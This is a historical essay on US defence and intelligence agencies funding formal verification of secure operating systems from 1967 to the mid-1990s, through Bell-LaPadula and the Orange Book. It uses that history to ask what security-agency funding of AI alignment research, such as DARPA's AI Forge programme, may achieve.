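# Security-agency funding of formal methods as a precedent for alignment funding

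## Proof, assurance and the claim of a precedent

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking software or hardware. The most ambitious is formal verification, proving mathematically that a system or its design meets a specification. From the late 1960s, US defence and intelligence bodies paid for research on formal verification because they had come to depend on computers they could not trust. Similar bodies now fund research on making AI systems understandable and controllable, most directly through AI Forge, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed with the US National Science Foundation.

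The likeness suggests that, just as agencies that wanted dependable missions paid for foundational work on provable software, agencies that want dependable AI may pay for such work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what it ought to pursue. That agencies may fund alignment needs little further argument, since a defence agency has already backed such a programme. It is far less certain what the funding will achieve. The older case can help here, because people have had decades to see its results.

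In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) traced the early part of that history, partly through interviews with participants. They warned that too much of the subject remained classified for anyone to write a definitive account. British research councils paid for most of their work, but the US Navy and the US Army Research Office, two of the sponsors in that history, also contributed.

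### What a proof adds to testing

Programmers mostly check software by running it, but there can be too many cases to try. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers in a computer at his university in Eindhoven. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew beforehand which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

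That is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a later commentary on the remark, points out that a program with few enough possible inputs can be proved correct by trying them all. Large programs have far too many inputs for this. Their size also makes errors more likely, and Dijkstra gave a rough formula for the effect. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of about p^N. A thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, give a program with a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

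Sampling can still give a fair estimate of how often a program will fail in ordinary use, but it is a poor guide to whether an attacker can make the program fail, because the attacker chooses the inputs and needs only one bad one. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference in 1967 that designers of shared computers had to regard the programs running on them as hostile. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, this is why people concerned with military security were so strongly drawn to program proof, which academic computer scientists were pursuing anyway and which seemed to offer certainty.

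To see how a proof works, suppose that a routine copies an incoming message into a block of memory 64 bytes long, with positions numbered from 0 to 63. The memory next to the block may hold data that control what the computer does next, and an attacker who can overwrite those data may be able to take over the machine. The routine must therefore never write outside its block. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Here it might be that, whatever the message's length or contents, the routine writes only to positions from 0 to 63.

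Suppose the routine rejects any message longer than 64 bytes. It copies any other message one byte at a time, starting at position 0 and moving up by one after each write, as long as the position is less than the message's length. The position never falls below the block, because it starts at 0 and only rises. No write can go beyond position 63, because the routine writes only when the position is less than the length, and the length is at most 64. This proves that every write stays inside the block for any message, including those no tester would think of.

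Now suppose the programmer typed "at most" instead of "less than". The routine writes one byte too many every time. For a message of up to 63 bytes, the extra byte still lands inside the block, so no test for writes outside the block will fail. Only a message of exactly 64 bytes causes a write outside it, at position 64. A careful tester would probably try that length. But someone attempting the proof would run into the error without having to think of that length, because they would get stuck at the step from "at most 64" to "no further than 63", which no longer follows.

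Something much like this happened with TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, which the computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer estimated runs on billions of machines. They tried to prove the routine correct, failed, and traced the failure to a bug. In the worst case, TimSort tried to use a position outside the bounds of an array, and the program crashed. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) explains when this happens and gives a repaired version, with a machine-checked proof that the bug is gone.

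The work took more than two million steps of inference and thousands of manual ones, according to CWI, the Dutch research centre where it took place. Dijkstra had already complained about the length of his own proof for a two-line loop, and did not think programmers could supply such a proof for every simple loop they wrote. Formal verification needed patrons in large part because of its cost.

A proof also covers only what is in its specification. The rule about the 64 bytes restricts writing, not reading, so a routine could obey it while reading neighbouring memory and disclosing the contents. Peters said in 1967 that several products on the market could stop a program from writing out of bounds but not from reading out of bounds, and that for classified material reading mattered just as much. Nor does a proof about a program's text show that the program will be translated correctly into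 machine instructions by the compiler or executed correctly by the hardware.

### Assurance, function and two kinds of proof

Assurance is evidence that a system does what someone claims it does. It is distinct from function, which is what the system offers to do. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, listed "specific security feature requirements" and "assurance requirements" separately. Passwords, classification labels on files and a log of who opened what are features, and assurance is the evidence that they work and that nobody can tamper with them.

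Two programs can have the same function but very different levels of assurance. Suppose one copy of the 64-byte routine has been tested on a few dozen messages and another comes with a proof. In ordinary use, nobody could tell them apart. A customer can see a missing feature in a demonstration, but not missing assurance, which gives some reason to expect that ordinary buyers will pay too little for assurance. Whether they did is an empirical question, but the possibility explains why a sponsor with unusual needs might have to fund it.

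Much of the later argument depends on the difference between two kinds of proof. A design proof shows that a system's specification satisfies a security model, which is a mathematical statement of what counts as secure. A code proof shows that the running program satisfies the specification. For a computer that several people share, the model might require that no program can access another's memory. The specification then describes how the system allocates blocks of memory and checks requests. If it allows two programs to receive overlapping blocks, the machine will be insecure even if the code follows the specification exactly. A design proof would expose that mistake, but not the slip between "less than" and "at most", because that slip exists only in the code.

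Calling a system "formally verified" means little unless the reader knows what its makers proved. Even the Orange Book's highest class required proof only of the design. According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, researchers in the later HACMS programme produced machine-checkable proofs that the code itself was safe and secure.

### The agencies and their reason to pay

Three kinds of sponsor recur in this history, all within the US Department of Defense, which its agencies now call the Department of War. The NSA's two jobs are foreign signals intelligence (intercepting other countries' communications) and cybersecurity, according to its *Mission & Combat Support* page. Its cybersecurity work includes protecting military communications and producing the codes that secure weapons systems. The agency therefore has a direct interest in trustworthy computers, though its intelligence work also benefits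 when the computers it targets are less trustworthy.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was called ARPA for parts of its history. It dates its origin to the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. It funds fundamental research until a concept has been shown to work, then relies on other organisations to put the result into use. Its budget of $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year covers all of its research, only part of which is on software or AI.

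The armed services buy and operate the systems, and they sponsor research when they need it for their own operations. In the early 1970s, the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division commissioned a study of secure computing and then supported the mathematical work that followed. The Navy had its own computer security specialists at the Naval Research Laboratory.

These bodies share a reason to spend, called mission assurance. The Department of Defense's *Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016), a directive revised in 2018, defines this as a process to protect or ensure the continued function and resilience of anything critical to the department's essential functions, including personnel, networks and supply chains. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI10-2400* (2026) still uses nearly the same words. When used to justify research, the term has a wider sense, which is that a military or intelligence task must not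 fail because its systems fail or because an enemy has subverted them. The directive is somewhat narrower, since it deals with managing risk to existing missions and allows that the acquisition and reliability of weapon systems may fall outside its scope.

Still, the wider sense describes a difference between these sponsors and most customers. A firm can compare the expected loss from a break-in with the price of preventing it, and may sensibly accept some break-ins. A commander whose communications fail in a war cannot average the loss over many years of peace. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that civil government and industry did not believe they faced the same level of threat as the defence sector, and so saw no need for the same formally verified systems.

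### What the money is now meant to study

Alignment, as defined above, leaves open what an AI system ought to pursue. On a narrow view, it ought to pursue whatever its operator intends. On a wider view, other people's interests or moral constraints also count, even against the operator's wishes. DARPA lists three areas of research for AI Forge: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour, especially by finding the internal mechanisms that cause it. Dijkstra made a somewhat similar argument when he held that nobody could convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope lay in taking its structure into account. "AI control" here means techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, though some researchers use the term more narrowly, for safeguards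 that should hold even if the AI is working against them. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs crafted to make a system fail. DARPA does not list alignment as an area, and the difference may be one of substance as well as vocabulary.

### Four questions for a precedent

One country's funding of one family of techniques cannot establish a general rule about research sponsorship. How much we can learn from it depends on what research it paid for that others would not have funded, which property the researchers studied, whether the results stayed open, and whether the sponsor used them.

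The hardest question to settle is what the money added, because nobody can rerun the history without it. By 1972 many academic computer scientists were working on program proof because they were generally dissatisfied with how people built software. Dijkstra wrote his notes at a Dutch technical university, and a European Union project helped to fund the work on TimSort. If others would have proved the same theorems anyway, the agencies' funding produced the proofs earlier and perhaps did little else. However, MacKenzie and Pottinger judged that security was the leading early field of application for formal verification, especially in the United States. Useful evidence that the funding mattered would be work that stopped when a grant stopped, or problems that no other customer wanted solved. AI companies have their own commercial reasons to want models that behave, so public funding for alignment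 must also be judged by what it adds.

Sponsors also choose what researchers try to prove. Defence officials used "security" mainly to mean confidentiality, the prevention of unauthorised disclosure, while banks cared more about integrity, the prevention of unauthorised alteration. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that many commercial users thought the Orange Book put too much emphasis on controlling disclosure. Even a flawless proof of confidentiality may be of little help to users who mainly need integrity. The gap between a sponsor's priorities and other people's could be wider for alignment, because a military sponsor has an evident interest in systems that do what their operator intends and much less interest in systems that would sometimes refuse.

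Openness determines who benefits from the work and who can check it. Academics need to publish, and any competent reader can find a flaw in a published proof. But an agency that breaks into foreign systems may not want methods for securing such systems to spread. The US government came to classify some automated theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, as auxiliary military equipment under its export controls. DARPA, by contrast, describes the tools from HACMS as publicly available. Different parts of the US government have thus restricted some tools and shared others, so official interest in a field is not enough to predict whether its results will be open.

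The funding can also be judged by whether the sponsor used the results. If a sponsor pays for research to make its missions dependable and then buys ordinary products, the research may still have scientific value, but it has not served its purpose. The sponsor also learns nothing about whether the proofs covered the failures that matter in practice. The judgment depends heavily on when it is made. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) wrote in *The HACMS program* that formal methods had offered the promise of software without exploitable bugs for decades, but that only recently had anyone been able to verify programs complex enough to be useful. Two of the three worked at DARPA and had reason to think well of the result. Even on their account, an official who reviewed the investment after ten or twenty years would have had good grounds for calling it a failure.

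## 1967–1980: the US military pays for a theory of computer security

Until the early 1960s, most computers ran one user's program at a time. Users handed in punched cards, waited hours and collected a printout. A defence agency could protect such a machine by locking it in a vault and admitting only people with the right clearance. Time-sharing let many people work on one computer at once from separate terminals. This spared them the wait, but it also meant that their programs and data shared the machine's memory.

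The Pentagon helped to create the security problem that it would soon pay people to solve. Its research agency, ARPA, had paid for much of the early work on time-sharing, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's (MIT) share of Multics. The designers of Multics made security a goal from the outset. According to Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, anyone who could run a program on any system of the mid-1960s could take over the whole machine.

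Universities could tolerate weak protection. They had to stop one program from overwriting another, but they cared little whether users read each other's data, and they let users decide who could see their own files. The armed services had rules about classified information that no user could waive.

### A warning and a classified report

In Atlantic City in April 1967, Bernard Peters of the NSA warned that programs might be hostile. He argued that security depended on the operating system, the software that controls everything else the machine runs, and that someone in authority would have to approve it. To make approval possible, he said, designers should confine the critical work to small, well-tested pieces of code. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Peters thought this would add no more than about 10 per cent to the cost of a minimally acceptable operating system.

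Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the government, opened the session. His paper *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967) treated leakage between users as one problem, called security in military settings and privacy in civilian ones. He found the civilian version less clearly structured, both legally and practically. The military had an advantage as a sponsor of mathematics because it already had definite rules about who could read what, and researchers could turn those rules into definitions.

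Soon afterwards, a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on an IBM computer that it used for a classified aircraft project. The Department of Defense found that it had no policy on this. In October 1967 ARPA organised a task force, chaired by Ware, under the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) gives the task force's purpose as recommending safeguards for classified information on shared computers.

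The task force proposed labelling users, terminals and files as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, as offices already did with documents. Users could read files at or below their own level, a rule usually called "no read up". But the task force saw that computing made it hard to keep the labels correct. A program might calculate a weapon's range from less sensitive data, so a label might have to change while the program ran.

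The report concluded that existing technology could not protect classified information on a computer that also served uncleared users. Most academic researchers could not read the report because it remained classified until 1975. Ware called the classification a "prudent step", explaining that readers would tend to treat the report as an authoritative statement by the department.

### The Anderson panel's case for spending

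The Air Force still wanted shared machines. Its Military Airlift Command mostly carried ordinary cargo and passengers, but it occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. The command wanted to process those missions on its new computers without shutting out uncleared staff. A computing centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with secret clearances to write models that analysts would apply to top-secret data. Lipner describes both requirements in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, drawing on his experience at MITRE, the research corporation that advised the Air Force on them.

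The System Development Corporation had already built one possible answer, partly with money from ARPA: ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system for classified work. Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* described its controls as based on a set-theoretic model of access rights. The system tracked the highest classification that a job had reached and labelled the job's new files accordingly. An Air Force review in 1969 found the risks and limitations too great, and several projects that had planned to use ADEPT-50 wound down.

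Major Roger Schell, who joined the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in 1971, thought Ware's group had described the problems but offered almost no solutions. His commanding officer wanted expert opinion behind any new programme, so in February 1972 Schell commissioned a panel. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's findings that October.

Part of the case came from "tiger teams", specialists who test a system by attacking it, now usually called red teams. Every known team had succeeded. After one break-in, programmers spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to a large operating system. In a second exercise, attackers broke into the repaired system with less than one person-week of effort. The panel estimated that such repairs cost $500,000 and raised the cost of a successful attack from $3,000 to $8,000. If a team had failed,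 that would not have shown that the system was secure, because tests can miss flaws.

The panel also argued that insecurity wasted money. To keep classified data separate, the Air Force used extra computers, ran secret jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, and cleared every user of a machine for the most sensitive data on it. The panel estimated that such practices cost about $100 million a year. It started from data-processing costs of $347 million a year and estimated that the practices raised the cost of a system by an average of 40 per cent. Removing that mark-up would save about $99 million. But a footnote described the 40 per cent as a share of total costs, which would give $139 million, so the $100 million figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

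The panel proposed spending $8 million over six fiscal years on a secure prototype. Supporting equipment, interim fixes and exploratory research, which it listed separately, brought the full plan to nearly $30 million, less than a third of one year's claimed losses.

Anderson wrote that "virtually nothing" under way applied to the Air Force's problem, and that there was little hope that others would solve it on their own. This is useful evidence that military money added something, but it came from people with a stake in the funding. The panel included staff of MITRE, Case Western Reserve University and the System Development Corporation, all of which took part in the research that followed. Still, Anderson's explanation for the gap was plausible. Commercial designers had assumed that violations would be accidental, because most of their customers saw no reason to expect deliberate attacks.

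In an article first published in 1979, Schell (2015) based the argument on commanders' duties as well as cost. He wrote that the service had become an "electronic Air Force" and that a commander responsible for security had to be able to ask how its computers could fail.

### The reference monitor and the security kernel

The panel took its main technical ideas from Schell, including the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program may do on its user's behalf. The list is like a grid, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. The entry where a row and column meet might allow reading but not writing.

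Anderson required any mechanism that did this checking to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system fell short of these requirements. The hardware kept a user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off. An attacker who could misdirect the operating system could therefore reach memory outside the program's own area. The operating system itself could not meet the third requirement, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

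A security kernel is the software part of a reference monitor. Designers put the security checks in this small core and build the rest of the operating system on top. If the kernel is correct, a mistake outside it may still crash a program or lose somebody's work, but it cannot give users data they have no permission to see.

MITRE built a demonstration kernel of about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. GCOS III was at least 200 times as large, though it also had far more functions. A complete proof seemed possible for a kernel this small. The small size also made sabotage harder, because fewer people had to work on the kernel and an enemy agent among them had less code in which to hide a backdoor.

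### The Bell–LaPadula model

Proving that a kernel was secure required a definition of "secure". Between 1972 and 1976, the Electronic Systems Division paid for work on one at Case Western Reserve and at MITRE. The definition by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE prevailed. They divided a system into subjects, which are users and the programs acting for them, and objects, such as files. Each subject has a clearance level and each object a classification level, from unclassified up to top secret. Their simple security property, also called the no-read-up rule, is that a subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.

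Suppose a computer holds a top-secret war plan and an unclassified canteen menu. Alice has a top-secret clearance and Bob has none. Under the simple security property, Alice can read both files, but Bob can read only the menu.

Suppose Bob gives Alice a useful program for sorting text. When she runs it, it has her clearance. It sorts her text, but it also copies the war plan into the menu file, which Bob then opens and reads. Nobody has read up, because a top-secret subject read the top-secret file and Bob read an unclassified one. The leak occurred when the program wrote the plan to the unclassified file, and the simple security property does not restrict writing.

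Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of the Anderson panel, introduced the name "Trojan horse" for a program like Bob's, which does its advertised job while secretly breaking security. With paper documents, the services trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into unclassified files. They could not extend that trust to every program a cleared person might run, and checking each one for hidden functions would have been daunting.

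Bell and LaPadula's solution was the *-property, pronounced "star property". If a subject can read object o₁ and write to object o₂ at the same time, L(o₂) must be at least as high as L(o₁). In the example, o₁ is the war plan and o₂ is the menu, which has the lower level, so the system blocks Bob's program from writing to the menu while the plan is open. The rule applies to honest and malicious programs alike, so the system doesn't have to detect malice, but Alice cannot correct the price of soup while her editor has the war plan open.

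Their Basic Security Theorem treats a running system as a series of states, each recording who currently has access to what. A state is secure if it satisfies the simple security property, the *-property and any further permissions that individuals have set. According to the theorem, the system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state and each change of state meets conditions that preserve these three requirements.

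The reasoning is mathematical induction. The starting state is secure, and if any state is secure then so is the next one, so every state the system can reach is secure. In the example, the system might start with no files open. Bob's program asks to read the war plan, and the kernel allows it because the resulting state would be secure. The program then asks to write to the menu, which would break the *-property, so the kernel blocks the request and the state doesn't change. The kernel only has to check the proposed next state, without analyzing the program's purpose or every sequence of requests an attacker might try.

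In 1979 Schell told Air Force readers that this made a kernel's design "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered. He assumed that the kernel followed the model exactly. He also assumed that the model captured what people meant by security, which the theorem could not show. Induction works for any condition that each change preserves, even a foolish one, and John McLean later used this weakness in his System Z example.

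The model's inventors may have had more modest hopes. Ricker, a former MITRE colleague, recalls in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026) that they meant it as a first step in learning to reason between models and specifications, and that they disclaimed responsibility for its later use as a national requirement. This is one man's memory, decades later, but Bell himself wrote in 1988 that simple rules had to be refined to fit reality better.

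### Where real computers broke the model

The *-property made even ordinary printing difficult. A print spooler collects documents from many users and puts each in the queue for a suitable printer. It needs top-secret status to read Alice's war plan, but the *-property would then stop it from putting Bob's menu in the queue for the unclassified printer. An office could build a separate printing system for each classification, but designers of shared machines found it more practical to exempt the spooler. They called such programs "trusted subjects".

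Each exemption meant more to prove. Besides showing that the kernel enforced the two properties, somebody had to show that the spooler would never mix information of different levels, even under attack, and do the same for backup programs and network connections. Kernels had been attractive because people could concentrate their checking on a small piece of code, and trusted subjects made that piece larger.

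Ricker describes a related difficulty his group met at MITRE. Assurance at one layer of software did not carry over to the layers above. For example, an operating system might protect whole files correctly while a database kept records of several classifications in one file. If the database attached the wrong label to a record, the proof about the files would not help.

Covert channels were harder to deal with, because they let information escape without any program breaking the rules. Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the term into the open literature in 1973, in a paper on protecting customers' data on a computing service. Defence specialists already knew of these channels.

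For example, the Trojan horse that Alice is running could use the menu to leak the war plan to Bob. To avoid confusion, most shared systems stop one user from changing a file while another is reading it. Suppose the Trojan horse has read the war plan and is to send Bob the binary digits 1011, one per second. Each second, Bob's program tries to write to the menu, and it records a 1 if the system refuses and a 0 if the write succeeds. The Trojan horse holds the menu open for reading during the first, third and fourth seconds and leaves it alone during the second, so Bob's program records 1011.

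Both programs have obeyed the model. It allows a top-secret subject to read an unclassified file and an uncleared subject to write to one, and the Trojan horse has written nothing. The information passed through the file lock, which the model would not normally treat as an object because nobody intended it to store information. At one digit per second and eight digits per character, a 2,000-character document would take about four and a half hours to send, and a 64-digit encryption key just over a minute. Programs can also signal through timing. For instance, one program can keep the processor busy until an agreed moment, and another can read the clock to see when it gets its turn.

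Designers could close some of these channels by giving users the appearance of separate resources, but this often slowed the machine for everyone. A 1976 theoretical analysis found that no algorithm could certify the safety of every possible protection system, though one might still succeed with more restricted designs. In the 1980 paper *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, Walker, who then led the Pentagon's computer security work, conceded that some channels could never be prevented, since a person could always send a signal by switching off the power.

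Walker described one user who would accept covert channels about as fast as a teletype, assuming that physical measures could control them, but not channels as fast as a line printer. Teletypes commonly printed around ten characters a second, fast enough to leak the 2,000-character document in under four minutes. Researchers had hoped to prove that secrets could not leak, but users now had to decide what rate of leakage to accept.

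### The first attempts at proof

Proving that a real system satisfied even this imperfect model was slow work. In about 1973, SRI International, a research institute in California, began work on the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) with NSA funding. The SRI team aimed at a whole operating system because they thought a kernel would tie the design too closely to one security model. They divided the design into layers and wrote a 400-page formal specification. They spent much of their effort on proofs that the design satisfied a security model based on Bell and LaPadula's, with similar rules for integrity. They also did some proofs of the code, but in 1980 they suggested that PSOS might better stand for "potentially secure operating system".

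Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wrote a kernel to let the Unix operating system run securely on a PDP-11 and concentrated on verifying its low-level code. They verified 35 to 40 per cent of it and claimed that, with enough resources, they could have verified the rest. They never finished, and the remaining code might have been harder to verify, so their partial success does not establish whether they were right.

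The Department of Defense put similar ideas into a procurement contract for Autodin II, a network meant to carry data of several classifications. In late 1976 it chose a team led by Western Union that promised a kernel and formal verification. The department had not properly defined "kernel" or said what verification it required, and the parties ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification". The network gained its security certification two and a half years late. In 1982, amid worries about Autodin II's cost and whether it would survive an attack, the department cancelled it in favour of a more conventional network protected by encryption. The case shows the danger of buying a research idea before being able to state what would count as delivering it, though it is little evidence about the value of proof.

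These projects produced tools and methods that other people could use. The most general was the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, which was not specific to security. Robert Boyer of SRI developed it with J Strother Moore, then at Xerox, and it became the key tool for automating SRI's early proofs. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that government agencies responsible for secure computing gave SRI a series of grants in the 1970s to develop and apply formal techniques. The agencies thus paid for an important early use of the prover, but they cannot take all the credit for inventing it, partly because Moore worked for a private company.

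SRI also developed a method for writing specifications in layers, which Walker said was widely used on later projects, and a tool that traced information flows through a specification to find covert channels. At the University of Texas, Donald Good developed Gypsy, a system for verifying programs. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, support from agencies interested in security was certainly important in developing both Gypsy and the SRI method.

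### How the sponsors behaved

In the early 1970s, Schell's division of the Air Force took the lead, paying for work to solve a specific problem of its own. Anderson's panel contrasted this with ARPA, whose projects, it complained, seemed to pursue whatever interested their principal investigators and lacked a coherent approach to the Air Force's problem. However, the Air Force turned out to be a less reliable funder than ARPA.

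Schell had arranged for the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell to share the cost of Project Guardian, which was to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. It would have carried out the Anderson plan more fully than any other project. Air Force headquarters never fully backed the funding, and by 1976 the arrangement had collapsed. Lipner says that some senior executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors may also have doubted whether one service should pay to solve a department-wide problem, and note that without their backing, support in Congress became uncertain too.

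Work on the new Multics stopped early in the design phase, and nobody completed the kernel. The manufacturer did not carry on alone, even though it already had a commercial product to build on, which is fairly direct evidence that the funding had mattered. The wider field survived largely because ARPA, whose programme was less focused, supported the research after the sponsor with the urgent need withdrew. By the late 1970s ARPA was funding or co-funding at least four projects to build secure operating systems, including the one at UCLA. This is a single case, so it cannot show that less focused sponsors usually play this role.

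The NSA mostly preferred not to be identified. Researchers with NSA grants could not openly name the agency as their source of funds, and its staff could not normally disclose their affiliation at technical meetings. Exceptions include Peters's speech and the two NSA employees whom the Anderson report names. The secrecy makes it hard to judge from published acknowledgements how much of the field the NSA supported.

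Stephen Walker worked at the NSA before moving to ARPA in 1974. There he ran the computer security programme and came to admire the agency's more open style. In 1978 he joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense and launched the Computer Security Initiative. When the NSA wanted equipment to protect communications, it told manufacturers exactly what to build and imposed strict secrecy. Walker wanted to encourage universities and companies without directing them closely or classifying their work. The initiative held seminars at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, in July 1979 and January 1980. *Computer Security Bibliography* (Discepolo 1980), compiled at MITRE for the initiative and approved for public release, lists the Anderson report.

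This openness had an economic reason. Walker explained that the department relied on commercial operating systems and could neither justify the expense of developing its own nor pay several manufacturers to develop secure ones. It would instead pay for a few demonstrations and share the methods. One demonstration was a Unix-compatible system, which Ford Aerospace won the contract to build in 1978 after competing with another company on the design. Walker hoped manufacturers would then build similar products with their own money, because he believed the market for them was large and growing.

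Walker wrote in 1980 that the spread of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on any other single activity, and he made it the initiative's main technical priority. He thought the greatest risks were errors in specifications and in the code written from them. Nobody could yet verify compilers, so even a system with a complete code proof would have to rely on testing for the compilation step.

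## 1981–1995: the Orange Book makes proof a condition of purchase

Walker expected manufacturers to build trusted systems with their own money. Buyers would need a way to tell which systems were trustworthy and which were merely advertised that way, so he wanted a government centre to inspect the products and publish its findings. The NSA had the money and expertise to run the centre, but Walker doubted it would treat companies and universities as partners.

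### A centre inside the NSA

The agency's communications security specialists belonged to a tradition dating from the First World War. They relied on secrecy because a traditional code failed as soon as an enemy learned its key, and even a general idea of how an encryption device worked could help the enemy. They accepted a very small chance that somebody would break a code. Computer security owed much more to academics, who needed to publish, and many of them hoped to prove that nobody could penetrate a system at all.

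George Jelen, an NSA officer, argued in 1985 that if people could prove a system impenetrable, they would gain nothing by keeping it secret. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe this argument as heretical within the agency, but also naive. Covert channels had already shown that the specification behind such a proof could leave out a great deal.

Walker first proposed an independent office within the NSA, without success. Early in 1980 he began circulating a plan to put the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, partly funded by the Department of Commerce. That August he explained it to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman. Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop it. Then he asked what had happened to Walker's earlier idea, offered to support it, and agreed that the centre should not work the way communications security did. Walker did not know that Inman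 had already privately agreed on this outcome with Walker's boss, Gerald Dineen.

The centre opened at the NSA in 1981 with Schell as its deputy director. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the threat of losing the field to another body had prompted the agency to act. The centre later lost its independence. In 1985 the NSA merged its computer security and communications security work, and by 1990 it had absorbed the centre's research and evaluation functions.

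### Seven classes, from D to A1

The centre offered to evaluate products free of charge and to list those that passed, so that government buyers could choose from the list. It first needed criteria. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had drafted a scale of levels in 1979, and a small group that included Nibaldi, Schell and James Anderson began revising it. Schaefer, who joined the centre as chief scientist in April 1982, describes the work in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*

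Some people at MITRE wanted to let developers pick the features and assurances that suited a particular use. Schell wanted a single ranked set of classes. He argued that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing technical ideas, and that they needed to be able to ask for a given class "or higher". The group adopted Schell's approach, and its first draft, in May 1982, cited a real or planned system as an example for nearly every class.

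| Class | Main requirements added | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users identify themselves and control access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | A log of what each individual does; no leftover data in reused storage | RACF, an IBM security add-on |
| B1 | Classification labels on files, with rules that users cannot waive | Honeywell's GCOS, with labels added |
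| B2 | Those rules for everything users can reach; a formal security model; a search for covert channels | Multics |
| B3 | A simple trusted core that checks every access; a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | The abandoned Guardian version of Multics |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, and a proof that it satisfies the model | SCOMP, a Honeywell minicomputer, and three other projects |

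A manufacturer could meet the requirements up to B1 mostly by adding to an existing product, but from B2 upwards it generally had to design the system around security. A1 required few new features. Schaefer describes an A1 product as essentially a B3 product with a formally verified design, so comparing the two classes gives a fair measure of what people would pay for proof.

The centre published the final version in August 1983. It hoped manufacturers would start at C2, move on to B1, which staff called "training wheels" for mandatory controls, and then build the systems that really mattered, at B2 and above. The Department of Defense adopted the criteria as a standard in December 1985, although more than one agency had wanted them to be optional, arguing that nobody had validated the threat.

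The Orange Book's rating classes had a drawback that European governments later tried to avoid. Higher classes required both more elaborate functions and stronger evidence, so a very simple device could not earn a high rating however thoroughly its makers had proved it correct, even though simple devices were the easiest to prove. Foreign observers, especially in Britain, thought A1 projects struggled partly because the systems were so complex. The international criteria that replaced the Orange Book largely separated function from assurance.

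### Why A1 stopped at the design

Nibaldi's scale had gone further than A1. Her fourth level required proof that a detailed specification satisfied the security model, and her fifth extended the proof to the program's source code. At the sixth, evaluators would also analyse the compiler's output and verify the relevant hardware, which she expected to remain out of reach throughout the 1980s. The 1982 draft kept a class A2 for verified code but could not give an example. Drafts still included the class in January 1983, but the official version that August replaced it with a speculative section on what might come after A1. Schaefer says it made no sense to set requirements beyond the state of the art, because somebody would have to rewrite them if the technology ever caught up.

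Code proof was still far from practical. The Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of over 4,000 lines verified with Donald Good's Gypsy system, was one of the few early verification projects that anyone finished. In 1987 the verification specialists Young and McHugh used it as a benchmark and estimated that a highly trained person could verify two to six lines of code in a working day. They estimated that there were fewer than 200 such people.

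At that pace, one specialist working 250 days a year would take about three to eight years to get through 4,000 lines. MITRE's demonstration kernel of 1,000 instructions would have taken eight months to two years, which a sponsor might well have accepted. But kernels had grown, and SCOMP needed about 20,000 lines of trusted software, or 13 to 40 years of a specialist's time. A later kernel with almost 50,000 statements would have taken 33 to 100 years, even if larger programs were no harder per line, and its makers would have had to redo some of the proof whenever they changed the code.

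The compromise angered Boyer and Moore, whose theorem prover had automated SRI's early proofs. In 1985 they wrote that a program with a verified design was "unworthy of trust" until someone showed that the running program implemented the design. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated one wrote and checked the specification. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Department of Defense had authorised it in an official standard.

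Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS at SRI, thought it sensible to start by proving the design. If the specification was wrong, he said, proofs about the code were irrelevant. He also thought it unrealistic to prove a whole system from the hardware up, because the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished. The immediate benefit of attempting a proof, in his view, was that it exposed design flaws.

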